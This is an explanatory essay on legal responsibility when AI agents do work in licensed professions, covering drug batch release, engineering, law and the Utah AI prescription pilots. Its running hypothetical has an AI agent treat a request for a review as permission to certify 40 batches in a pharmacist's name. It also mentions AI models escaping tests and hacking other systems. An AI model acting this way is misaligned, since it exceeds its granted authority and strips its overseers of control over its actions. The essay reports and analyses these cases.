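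*Mazur* does not directly address software, since its rule is about what an unauthorised "person" may do. The simplest reading is that a solicitor who uses an AI agent is doing the task herself with a tool. But Lady Justice Andrews's caution would still have some force. If the AI agent chose the strategy and wrote to the other side while the solicitor looked at the case once a month, it would be hard to argue that she was conducting it.

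### A common test

Engineers and lawyers developed these rules separately but arrived at roughly the same test. The professional must be competent to judge the work, be involved before it is complete, and have the power to change or reject it. She also needs records of her involvement and her changes.

Engineering rules contain all four parts. Lawyers' rules are looser about involvement, because Rule 11 doesn't govern how a brief is written. A partner who first sees it on the morning of the deadline can comply by reading it and looking up every case. The difference makes sense, because early involvement matters more when the final product doesn't show where the mistakes might be. A drawing may not show a wrong assumption about load, but anyone can tell from a finished brief which cases to look up.

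A batch record is more like the brief, since it sets out each step and test result, but an AI agent's summary of 40 batch records is more like the drawing. If the summary doesn't mention a deviation, the QP can't tell from it whether there was none or the agent missed it.

Competence is the only requirement whose absence AI can easily hide. NSPE's ethics board recalled an earlier case about an engineer who bought a CD-ROM that promised to let anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking. The board found it unethical for him to offer highway design to clients when he had no experience of it. A modern AI agent would produce far more convincing designs than that 1990s software, and an engineer who couldn't have produced them unaided would find their flaws harder to see.

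### Can an AI agent be supervised like a junior?

The English judges and the American engineers both compared AI to a junior colleague. Interns and paralegals have no licence to lose, so the objection that an AI agent lacks one applies to them too. Under the middle view, the supervisor faces the sanction because she is the one with a licence.

Juniors have other reasons to be careful, such as keeping their jobs and eventually qualifying. The SRA expects them to raise problems in good time and never to work outside what the supervisor has delegated. A paralegal who isn't sure whether she may send a letter will usually ask, because sending it could get her fired. An AI agent may have instructions to ask, but the one in the batch example took a request for a review as permission to certify. Its supervisor can't rely on it to be careful, so she has to limit what it can do, for instance by giving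 it access to the records but not the right to certify.

The objection about speed is more serious. The SRA warns that if one person supervises too many people, supervision becomes infrequent and reactive. A single AI agent can produce as much as a large team, but its supervisor can't read any faster, so she can't supervise it if that requires following the work as it happens.

One reply is that an engineer could have the AI agent stop after choosing the loads and again after sizing the beams, and continue only when she has approved each step. She would lose some of the speed, but the time between steps would still be much shorter than with an intern. This seems right to me for design work, because a design has natural stopping points.

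Another reply is that the professional can check a sample of the work. The SRA allows this for routine work, but batch release isn't low-risk. Sampling works well if mistakes are scattered at random, but an AI system can make the same mistake whenever a certain condition holds. Sampling a few classifications from each site would not have exposed the tool that never rated a packaging site's deviations as high-risk.

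A supervisor can also question an AI agent about its work, as she would a junior, and it will answer at once and at any length. But the judges in *Ayinde* warned that these tools can make confident assertions that are untrue, so she has to check the explanation against the files. A junior also earns more freedom with each year of good work, whereas an AI agent's record may no longer show how well it will perform once the vendor changes the model.

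Some engineers would rather call AI a tool than compare it to a junior. In 1990 NSPE's ethics board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-assisted design software, and nobody now thinks of that software as a junior. The tool label suits a program that carries out the engineer's choices, but it suits an AI agent less well when the agent makes some of the choices itself, because someone still has to examine them. The comparison with a junior is most useful for an AI agent that proposes something and then waits for an answer.

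### Twelve minutes of supervision

The QP in the 40-batch example is competent to judge the work, but she fails the rest of the test. She wasn't involved in the certifications at any stage. She could have closed the session, but she didn't know what the AI agent was doing, so that power was of little use. The audit trail contains only her name, so it doesn't record any supervision. An engineer in the same position would have her seal on 40 drawings that she had neither directed nor seen.

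Under the middle view, a licensed professional may delegate work to an AI agent, but the agent may not sign for her. NCEES and EU rules both require a digital signature to be under the signer's sole control. Federal courts are less strict about who files a lawyer's brief, but she must authorise the filing first.

Suppose instead that she writes down what the AI agent must check, tests the agent on old batches whose problems she already knows, and removes its access to the certification function. When the list arrives, she opens the record with the deviation and sets that batch aside. She also opens some of the records that the agent passed, notes what she looked at, and certifies the 39 batches herself. That would probably satisfy the common test, and it would give her much of the "on-going assurance" that Annex 16 requires.

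If she had read the list and certified the 39 batches without opening a file, the answer would be less clear. Annex 16 may permit this if she had good reason to rely on the AI agent, but an engineering board would probably regard it as a review after the fact. So the middle view can be stricter than the EU rules about how closely she must follow the work, though it is more lenient about the consequences if she doesn't.

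She could correct this by following the rule for an engineer who takes over a project. She would have to make every judgment about the 40 batches again, but the laboratory wouldn't have to repeat its tests.

Meanwhile, she would answer for what happened in her session. She could not blame the AI agent for misreading her request, just as a barrister could not blame a pupil for an invented case. But the factory set up a system that let one open session certify 40 batches, and Justice Marshall would have wanted the factory to answer as well.

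## The firm or the AI developer should answer instead

In the 40-batch example, the developer and the factory, not the QP, trained the AI agent, chose the batch-record software, and decided that one morning login would unlock certification for the whole day. Both earn money from those choices. On the fourth view, one or both of them should answer for what the AI agent did, whether or not the 40 certifications are valid.

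### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if she had little control over it, while the technology keeps its good reputation. A car's crumple zone, by contrast, absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect one was wrong. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

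Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. They had a little over four minutes and reacted wrongly. Airbus knew about the icing problem but hadn't yet replaced the sensors on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so anything that goes wrong after that looks like pilot error. For decades, American rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible", while computers have taken over more of the flying.

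A QP could end up in a similar position. Her name goes on every batch, even when software does much of the review. If the factory gives her an AI agent and then doubles the number of batches she must release, she has less control over each one but the same responsibility for it.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and doesn't think every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The screen showed that no dose had gone through, so the technicians gave another. The public mostly blamed the manufacturer, partly because the technicians couldn't have known, and partly because investigators had spent months on the case before newspapers reported it. The QP couldn't see what was happening either, but an investigator who starts from the audit trail will find only her name.

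How well the idea fits her depends on facts the example doesn't give. It fits very well if the factory told her to use the AI agent and set her a target of 40 batches a morning, but hardly at all if she installed the agent herself against company policy. Artzt and deVadoss propose a useful test in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*. Human oversight is meaningful only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. Otherwise, they argue, legal duties should follow from the organisation's choice to let the AI agent act without review.

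### Is there anyone left to blame?

Some philosophers think that nobody, not just the operator, can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that such machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine because she can predict and control what it does. But neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict a machine that learns, so neither has enough control to be responsible for its behaviour, and the machine can't be responsible either.

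The weak step in Matthias's argument is the assumption that people are responsible only for what they could predict. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day is responsible if a barn catches fire, even though he couldn't tell whose barn it would be. Nobody at the factory predicted that the AI agent would certify 40 batches, but it was easy to foresee that software with the right to certify might use it. Matthias's argument is more persuasive where the people involved took every sensible precaution and the system still did something bizarre. Even then, it shows only that nobody deserves blame, and the law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them.

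Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, mention a newer idea from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, "responsibility abundance", in which too many parties could be held responsible rather than too few. That seems to describe the 40 batches better, because the QP can blame the factory, the factory can blame the developer, and the developer can blame the QP for leaving the session open.

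### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study accident law suggest putting the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Logging out is easy for the QP, but if she does it five times a day and forgets once in a thousand times, she will forget about once in a year of 220 working days. The factory can change the software once so that every certification needs a fresh login, and then it no longer matters whether she forgets.

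The developer can make changes that help every customer, such as training the AI model to stop before it does anything irreversible. But it probably doesn't know which button in this factory's software certifies a batch. The factory does, and it can restrict what the AI agent can reach. If only one of them had to pay, the other would have less reason to take these precautions. This is a reason to make both pay, in proportion to what each could have prevented.

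Another reason to hold the firm or the developer liable is that it can insure against the loss. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that the manufacturer should pay whether or not it had been careless, because it could insure against such injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the drink. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning also applies to most companies that train or deploy AI. A QP is in a different position, since she can't raise the price of tablets and couldn't pay for a national recall out of her salary.

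The usual objection is that such liability would slow innovation. In a commentary on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a fair answer if courts can trace the harm correctly, but it is less convincing if the developer also pays for harm that a careless customer caused.

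Insurance also weakens the deterrent, because damages may have little effect on an insured firm. That is a good reason to put someone's career at risk as well, but not necessarily the QP's.

### How people divide the blame

Recent experiments give mixed results on whether people blame the human or the machine.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a version where the user had ordered the hacking, the user's blame was 87 and the AI system's was 47. When the researchers added the developer, participants judged the developer highly causal and saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI system as less of one.

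Nyilasy and colleagues found the opposite tendency. In four studies with about 1,800 people, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and nobody could tell which member had caused it. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that human themselves, probably because they saw the AI system as less autonomous. The studies were not preregistered, but the result appeared in all four.

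The results are compatible because participants knew exactly what the AI system had decided in the hacking story, but not in the bank story. So a QP who can prove that the AI agent chose to certify may get a good deal of sympathy. If only her name is on the record and nobody can reconstruct what happened, people will probably hold her more responsible than if she had shared the work with a colleague.

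Taking choices away from the human doesn't seem to move responsibility to the developer either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had an AI system limit overseers to six, four, two or one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI system and its developer to be.

In the experiment most relevant to lawyers, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read about two accidents involving generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. About 36% blamed the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

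Three jurors began with the same division of fault in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One moved the AI system's 15% to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, which raised the company's to 47%. The third assigned 25% to the victim and 45% to the user, which lowered the company's share to 30%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and each party paid only for its own fault, the company would owe $55,000 under the first juror's division and $30,000 under the third's.

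When jurors could no longer blame the AI system, some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the company in 73% of the divisions that had blamed it. Many of those jurors had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% the user or the victim received more than proportional scaling would have given them. The jurors read short written stories, with no lawyers and no deliberation, and none of the users in the stories was a licensed professional. Still, the results suggest that ruling out blame for the AI system doesn't reliably shift that blame to the company.

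Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care "jointly and severally" liable, so that the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them. A careless QP would also be liable for the full amount, though a victim with a choice would normally pursue the factory, which has more money.

### Laws that hold individuals answerable

Lawmakers have sometimes rejected the argument that individuals inside large organisations have too little control to answer for what those organisations do. Three well-known legal regimes hold people responsible for what others did, and each requires something different of those people.

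The American responsible-corporate-officer doctrine is the harshest of these. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff about it, and they told him that the divisional vice-president was dealing with it, but the inspectors returned and found contamination again. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Park* (1975).

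Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so, without having to show that he had intended it or taken part in it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. Relying on his staff wasn't enough, because an earlier warning about similar conditions in Philadelphia had given him reason to doubt that his system worked.

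Although fifty dollars is a small penalty, the crime can carry a year in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although the government accepted that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. The same statute covers drugs, including "adulterated" ones like Purolea's.

Since 2016, British financial regulators have been able to penalise a senior manager if her firm broke a rule in an area she was responsible for and she didn't take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulator has to prove all of this, so it can't penalise her for her position alone. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the rule took effect.

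The duty extends to technology that someone else supplies. In 2018 the bank TSB moved millions of customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its IT supplier was ready. A manager who relies on a vendor's word when connecting an AI agent to a critical system could face similar questions.

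The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is closest to the QP's situation because it requires a personal certificate. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must each certify that they have reviewed its financial report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them recently. So they can't choose to stay ignorant, because they have to maintain a system that brings them the facts.

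An officer commits a crime under the Act only if she certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements. The penalty is up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if she does it wilfully. Knowledge is hard to prove. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act, although five of his former finance chiefs had testified against him.

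These laws are good evidence that holding a person answerable for a system isn't inherently unfair. But they hold presidents and senior managers answerable, not the person working most directly with the system. Park could order a warehouse cleaned, and Abarca could have delayed the migration. A QP has real power to refuse certification, but she may have no say over how the factory sets up its software. The same reasoning would apply first to whoever approved the AI agent's access to the batch records.

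None of the three pays the people who were hurt. The fines go to the state, and victims have to sue under other laws.

### Making the firm pay

An employer must normally compensate people whom an employee carelessly harms in the course of her work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability. If leaving the session open was careless, a patient harmed by the bad batch could use this rule against the factory. The rule may not help the patient if the QP is a contractor, as QPs at small drug companies often are. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a business isn't vicariously liable for someone who is genuinely self-employed.

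If only the AI agent made a mistake, the rule doesn't apply, because software can't legally be negligent. Nguyen and colleagues consider what would happen if courts treated an AI system like an employee, which is not yet the law. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case about a human employee, a jury put 19% of the fault on the employee and 45% on his employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's threshold for paying the whole award. If courts treated an AI system's share of the fault the same way, none of it could pass to the user.

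The English rule on school swimming lessons offers another route. It comes from *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury in a lesson that a contractor ran. Lord Sumption set out when an organisation answers for a contractor's carelessness as if it were its own:

- The victim is a child, a patient, or someone else who is especially dependent on the organisation's protection.
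- The organisation already had the victim in its care, so that it owed her a positive duty of protection.
- She had no control over how it performed that duty.
- It handed part of the duty itself to someone else, along with the control that goes with it.
- That person was careless in performing it.

A hospital patient easily meets the first three conditions, so a hospital that lets an AI agent prescribe in a doctor's name would be a natural defendant. But someone who buys tablets at a pharmacy isn't in the manufacturer's care. The last condition is also a problem, since an AI agent can't be careless any more than it can be an employee. A judge could ask instead whether a competent human would have done the same thing, but *Woodland* doesn't settle whether that test applies.

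California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A QP sued there as a user couldn't blame the AI agent's autonomy either. The law creates no new right to compensation, and Baker McKenzie points out that other defences survive, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. AB 316 leaves jurors in much the same position as the mock jurors who had just learned that the machine couldn't bear fault, and the factory can still argue that the QP was at fault.

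### Making the developer pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is the most important change for developers. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

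A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Outsiders have difficulty proving how an AI system works, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. A developer that controlled a later update generally can't escape liability by showing that the update introduced the defect.

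Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. A factory that has to recall 40 batches can't use it to recover its losses.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for legislation.

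American developers don't yet face a comparable federal rule. The draft SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger rules. The penalties would discipline developers without compensating victims, which the liability clause could do.

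The clause seems best suited to AI models that break out of tests and hack other companies' systems, a problem Rep. Jacobs mentions in the announcement. Those companies are plainly third parties, while a factory that chose to use an AI agent probably isn't. A patient is a third party, but someone would have to argue that certifying a batch is an action "against" her.

Other American proposals differ mainly in who could be held liable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, Rep. Lori Trahan's proposal to help third parties bring claims against AI developers. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt the companies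 and people who use their models. It would also void contracts in which a frontier developer makes others cover its losses.

VentureBeat reports that the RISE Act would instead protect developers from lawsuits if they publish details of their training data and testing, while doctors and lawyers who use AI would stay liable to their clients. Elish might recognise this as a crumple zone written into law. The Act's defenders could reply that professionals have a duty to check the output anyway, and can check it better if they know how the developer tested the system. That is reasonable for a doctor who reads a treatment plan before acting on it, but it doesn't help a QP whose AI agent acted before she had anything to read.

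### Who answers for the 40 batches

Suppose the factory ships all 40 batches after 9 December, and the one with the unresolved deviation makes patients ill.

The patients' civil claim is fairly simple and hardly involves AI. The tablets are a product and the factory made them, so under the new Directive the factory pays if the tablets were defective and caused the illness. It can't reduce the damages by blaming the AI developer or anyone else who contributed. The void certification may help the patients, because a court must presume a defect if a product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The patients could argue that the ban on releasing uncertified batches is such a requirement, though the factory could try to prove that the tablets were safe.

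The patients could also sue the developer, arguing that an AI agent is a defective product if it certifies medicines when somebody asks it for a list. This claim is harder to win because the agent is not part of the tablets. If it were part of an insulin pump, its developer would be liable as the maker of a defective component. The developer would also argue that the accident happened because the factory's software accepted certifications without a fresh login. Most patients would have little reason to sue the developer unless the factory was insolvent.

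Nobody fell ill from the 39 sound batches, so there are no injury claims over them, only the cost of recalling or recertifying them. The factory bears that cost unless its contract with the developer provides otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues expect companies to settle such matters by contract, but a medium-sized drug maker may have little power to change a large AI company's standard terms.

Regulatory responsibility is separate, and it would exist even if no patient had fallen ill. The authorities can order a recall, suspend the factory's manufacturing licence and suspend the QP, but none of these steps compensates anyone. The medicines rules would give them no obvious power over the AI developer, which has no manufacturing licence to lose. The rules also lack a close equivalent of the British duty on senior managers. If they had one, an inspector could ask the executive who approved the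 AI agent what he had done to keep it away from the certification function.

Criminal responsibility usually depends on the QP's state of mind. She asked for a list and didn't know about the certifications, so she didn't knowingly certify anything false and would have committed no crime under a law like Sarbanes-Oxley. A European prosecutor would need an offence that covers carelessness. But if she discovered the 40 entries that afternoon and let the trucks leave, she would be in a much worse position.

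American law is stricter if the batches went to the United States and a court there found them adulterated. Under *Park*, prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone knew what the AI agent had done. If American courts had jurisdiction over them, prosecutors could charge the QP, who could have closed the session, or the head of the factory. The head of the factory would have to argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation, which would be difficult because he could have told the IT department to require a password.

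## An authorised system may take the named person's place

Supporters of the fifth view would change the rule that requires a person to make the decision. They think that if a system does a job well enough, the law should authorise it to do it under its own name, and nobody should have to sign as though she had made the decision. Utah has come closest to trying this, with prescriptions.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

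In January 2026 Utah residents began using a chatbot from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood-pressure tablets and antidepressants. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines, laboratory tests and changes in her health, and applies clinical guidelines. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it can't renew controlled drugs, for which federal rules require the doctor's own two-factor login.

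In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argued that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, renewal by software that asks every patient about side effects may be more careful than the clinician's approval it replaces.

### The waived rules and the name on the prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to "authorize the renewal" of a prescription. Although it is titled a draft, the parties had signed it the previous October. The state did not license the software. Instead, its licensing division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice, or certain telehealth rules, against that use. The promise lasts 12 months, but either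 the office or the company can end it at any time.

A physician's name still goes on every prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company employs this physician, so there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", and the licensing standards that apply to her are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the division also promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role in a renewal is as "the named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Once the system sends renewals by itself, a physician's name could appear on thousands of prescriptions that she never saw, and the state would not discipline her for that alone.

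So Utah has authorised the system but kept the pretence that would be dropped under this view. The pretence is at least fairly open, because Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals come from an AI system, and pharmacists can refer any of those renewals to a Doctronic physician.

The patient can still sue, because the state's promise covers only its own enforcement. The office says that each company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, but self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay claims. The main terms of Doctronic's agreement have no insurance clause, though they require the company to protect the state from claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a later contract with a second company, Nolla Health, is stricter and bars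 Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI system's output.

### Results so far

The first results appeared in May 2026 and covered five months in which physicians approved every renewal before it went out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They thought 31% of the system's refusals were too cautious.

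A second physician reviewed a case only if the first didn't approve the renewal. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. This measure is generous, because the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. The physicians also judged each case on the information that the AI system had collected, so they might not have known about a symptom it had failed to ask about.

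A fairer comparison is how often doctors disagree with each other. Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as they did with each other. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed disagreements between its system and the physicians, and those reported were "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, and there was no robust evidence yet that it benefited patients.

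Doctronic was still in its first phase in August, so all its results come from renewals that a physician checked first. The case for replacing the physician depends on what happens without that check. Under the original agreement, renewals without a prior check would have begun after 250 patients. Physicians would have reviewed the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The office now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can leave the first phase.

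### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot, which it announced on 5 October 2026, goes further, because the AI system diagnoses the patient and starts treatment. An adult with acne fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later she has a treatment plan and perhaps a prescription. The system can choose only from approved creams and gels. It has to turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

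ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them all afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

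These numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of patients. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, where serious harm is unlikely anyway, but it would be poor evidence for the two blood thinners on Doctronic's list.

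### Federal law and the Healthy Technology Act

Utah can waive only its own rules. According to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB238*, federal law requires many drugs to be prescribed by a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. A pharmacist who dispenses such a drug without a valid prescription makes it legally "misbranded". This may be why Utah wants a physician's name on every prescription. The federal licensing requirement is met if she is the prescriber, but her name doesn't obviously help if the system is.

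The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lowers the pilots' risk of FDA action but doesn't make them lawful, and a later administration could decide to intervene.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if the state has authorised the system to prescribe it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system. Doctronic would probably fail the FDA condition. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that an FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Doctronic might also fail the state condition, because a promise not to enforce a licensing rule isn't clearly the same as permission to prescribe.

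The bill has made little progress. It was introduced on 7 January 2025, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* still showed it with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The person in the driving seat

Britain has put this view into law much more clearly, though for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself if the car can do so safely and legally in specified places and conditions. The safety principles behind this test must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Every authorised car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

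The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she commits no offence through the way it drives, even if it runs a red light. She must still insure it and keep it roadworthy. She must also take over if the car signals her to, and she loses her immunity if she doesn't do so in time. The car must give her enough time to get ready, which is some protection against the kind of sudden handover the Air France pilots faced.

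The regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime for both the company and its senior managers. The government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so its effects are still unknown.

Both the British user-in-charge and the Utah physician are excused for what a system does. The British Act puts an identified company in the user-in-charge's place. Utah leaves the physician's name on the prescription but removes the discipline that gave the name its value.

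Driving is an easier case in one respect, because passengers can reach their destination without anyone deciding whether the journey was legally valid. A prescription or a batch certificate has a legal effect, so a law modelled on the British Act would also have to provide that the system's decision has that effect.

### Can anyone strike off a system?

An AI system has no licence to lose, so it lacks a doctor's reason to resist pressure from an employer. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, ABC News, 2026). He and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

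One response is to license the AI system itself. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, would license AI systems as a new type of healthcare provider, with a bond and cover equivalent to malpractice insurance. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* would set up a "board of autonomous medical practice" for them. In an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the researcher Bergman describes a proposal under which an AI system would first have to match the median human score on all three US medical licensing exams, then work under supervision in a clinic, as newly qualified doctors do.

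A regulator may also be able to remove a system faster than it can remove a doctor. Utah can end a pilot without giving a reason, and every copy of the software then has to stop. That protects patients after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't replace a doctor who refuses beforehand. Nobody can bully software into ignoring a fixed threshold, but the company chooses the threshold. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, since reviewers had found some refusals too cautious, the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be better medicine, but commercial pressure would now act on the same setting, and one change affects every patient at once. A regulator that authorises the system would therefore need to approve such changes too.

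Some opponents want a human check whatever form the licence takes. A lobbyist for independent physicians told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that "an individual human" with healthcare training should act as a safety check, especially while these models are new. Utah's pilots have that check in their first phase, but later phases would remove it from most cases.

### Are the pilots too easy?

The pilots cover stable patients, familiar drugs and mild acne, so their results can't show how an AI system would handle a difficult case. Supporters can accept this because they propose to authorise a system only for the kinds of cases it has been tested on, and to send the rest to a doctor. If most renewals are routine, that would still save doctors a lot of time.

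It is harder to know which cases are simple enough to automate. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter saying that they had heard about the Doctronic pilot too late and wanted the state to suspend it immediately. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, added that a renewal often requires individual judgment about whether the patient's condition has changed or a laboratory test is overdue. Doctronic's system is supposed to ask about both, and how well it does so can be measured. But the original list of drugs included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the state later removed it. So at least one drug that the company and the state had accepted for automatic renewal turned out to be unsuitable.

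### An authorised system for batch release

The EU has no comparable scheme for medicines manufacturing, and legislators would have to change the medicines Directive to create one. In the nearest precedent, regulators can let a manufacturer skip certain tests on the finished product if data from the manufacturing process are good enough, but a QP must still certify the batch.

A new law could begin with established products and batches that have no open deviation. The manufacturer would hold the authorisation and answer to the inspectors for it, and would remain liable to patients for defective tablets. The system would have its own account, and the register would show its name and version instead of a QP's name. At first a QP would approve every release. Later she would review each release after the system had made it, and eventually she would review only a sample.

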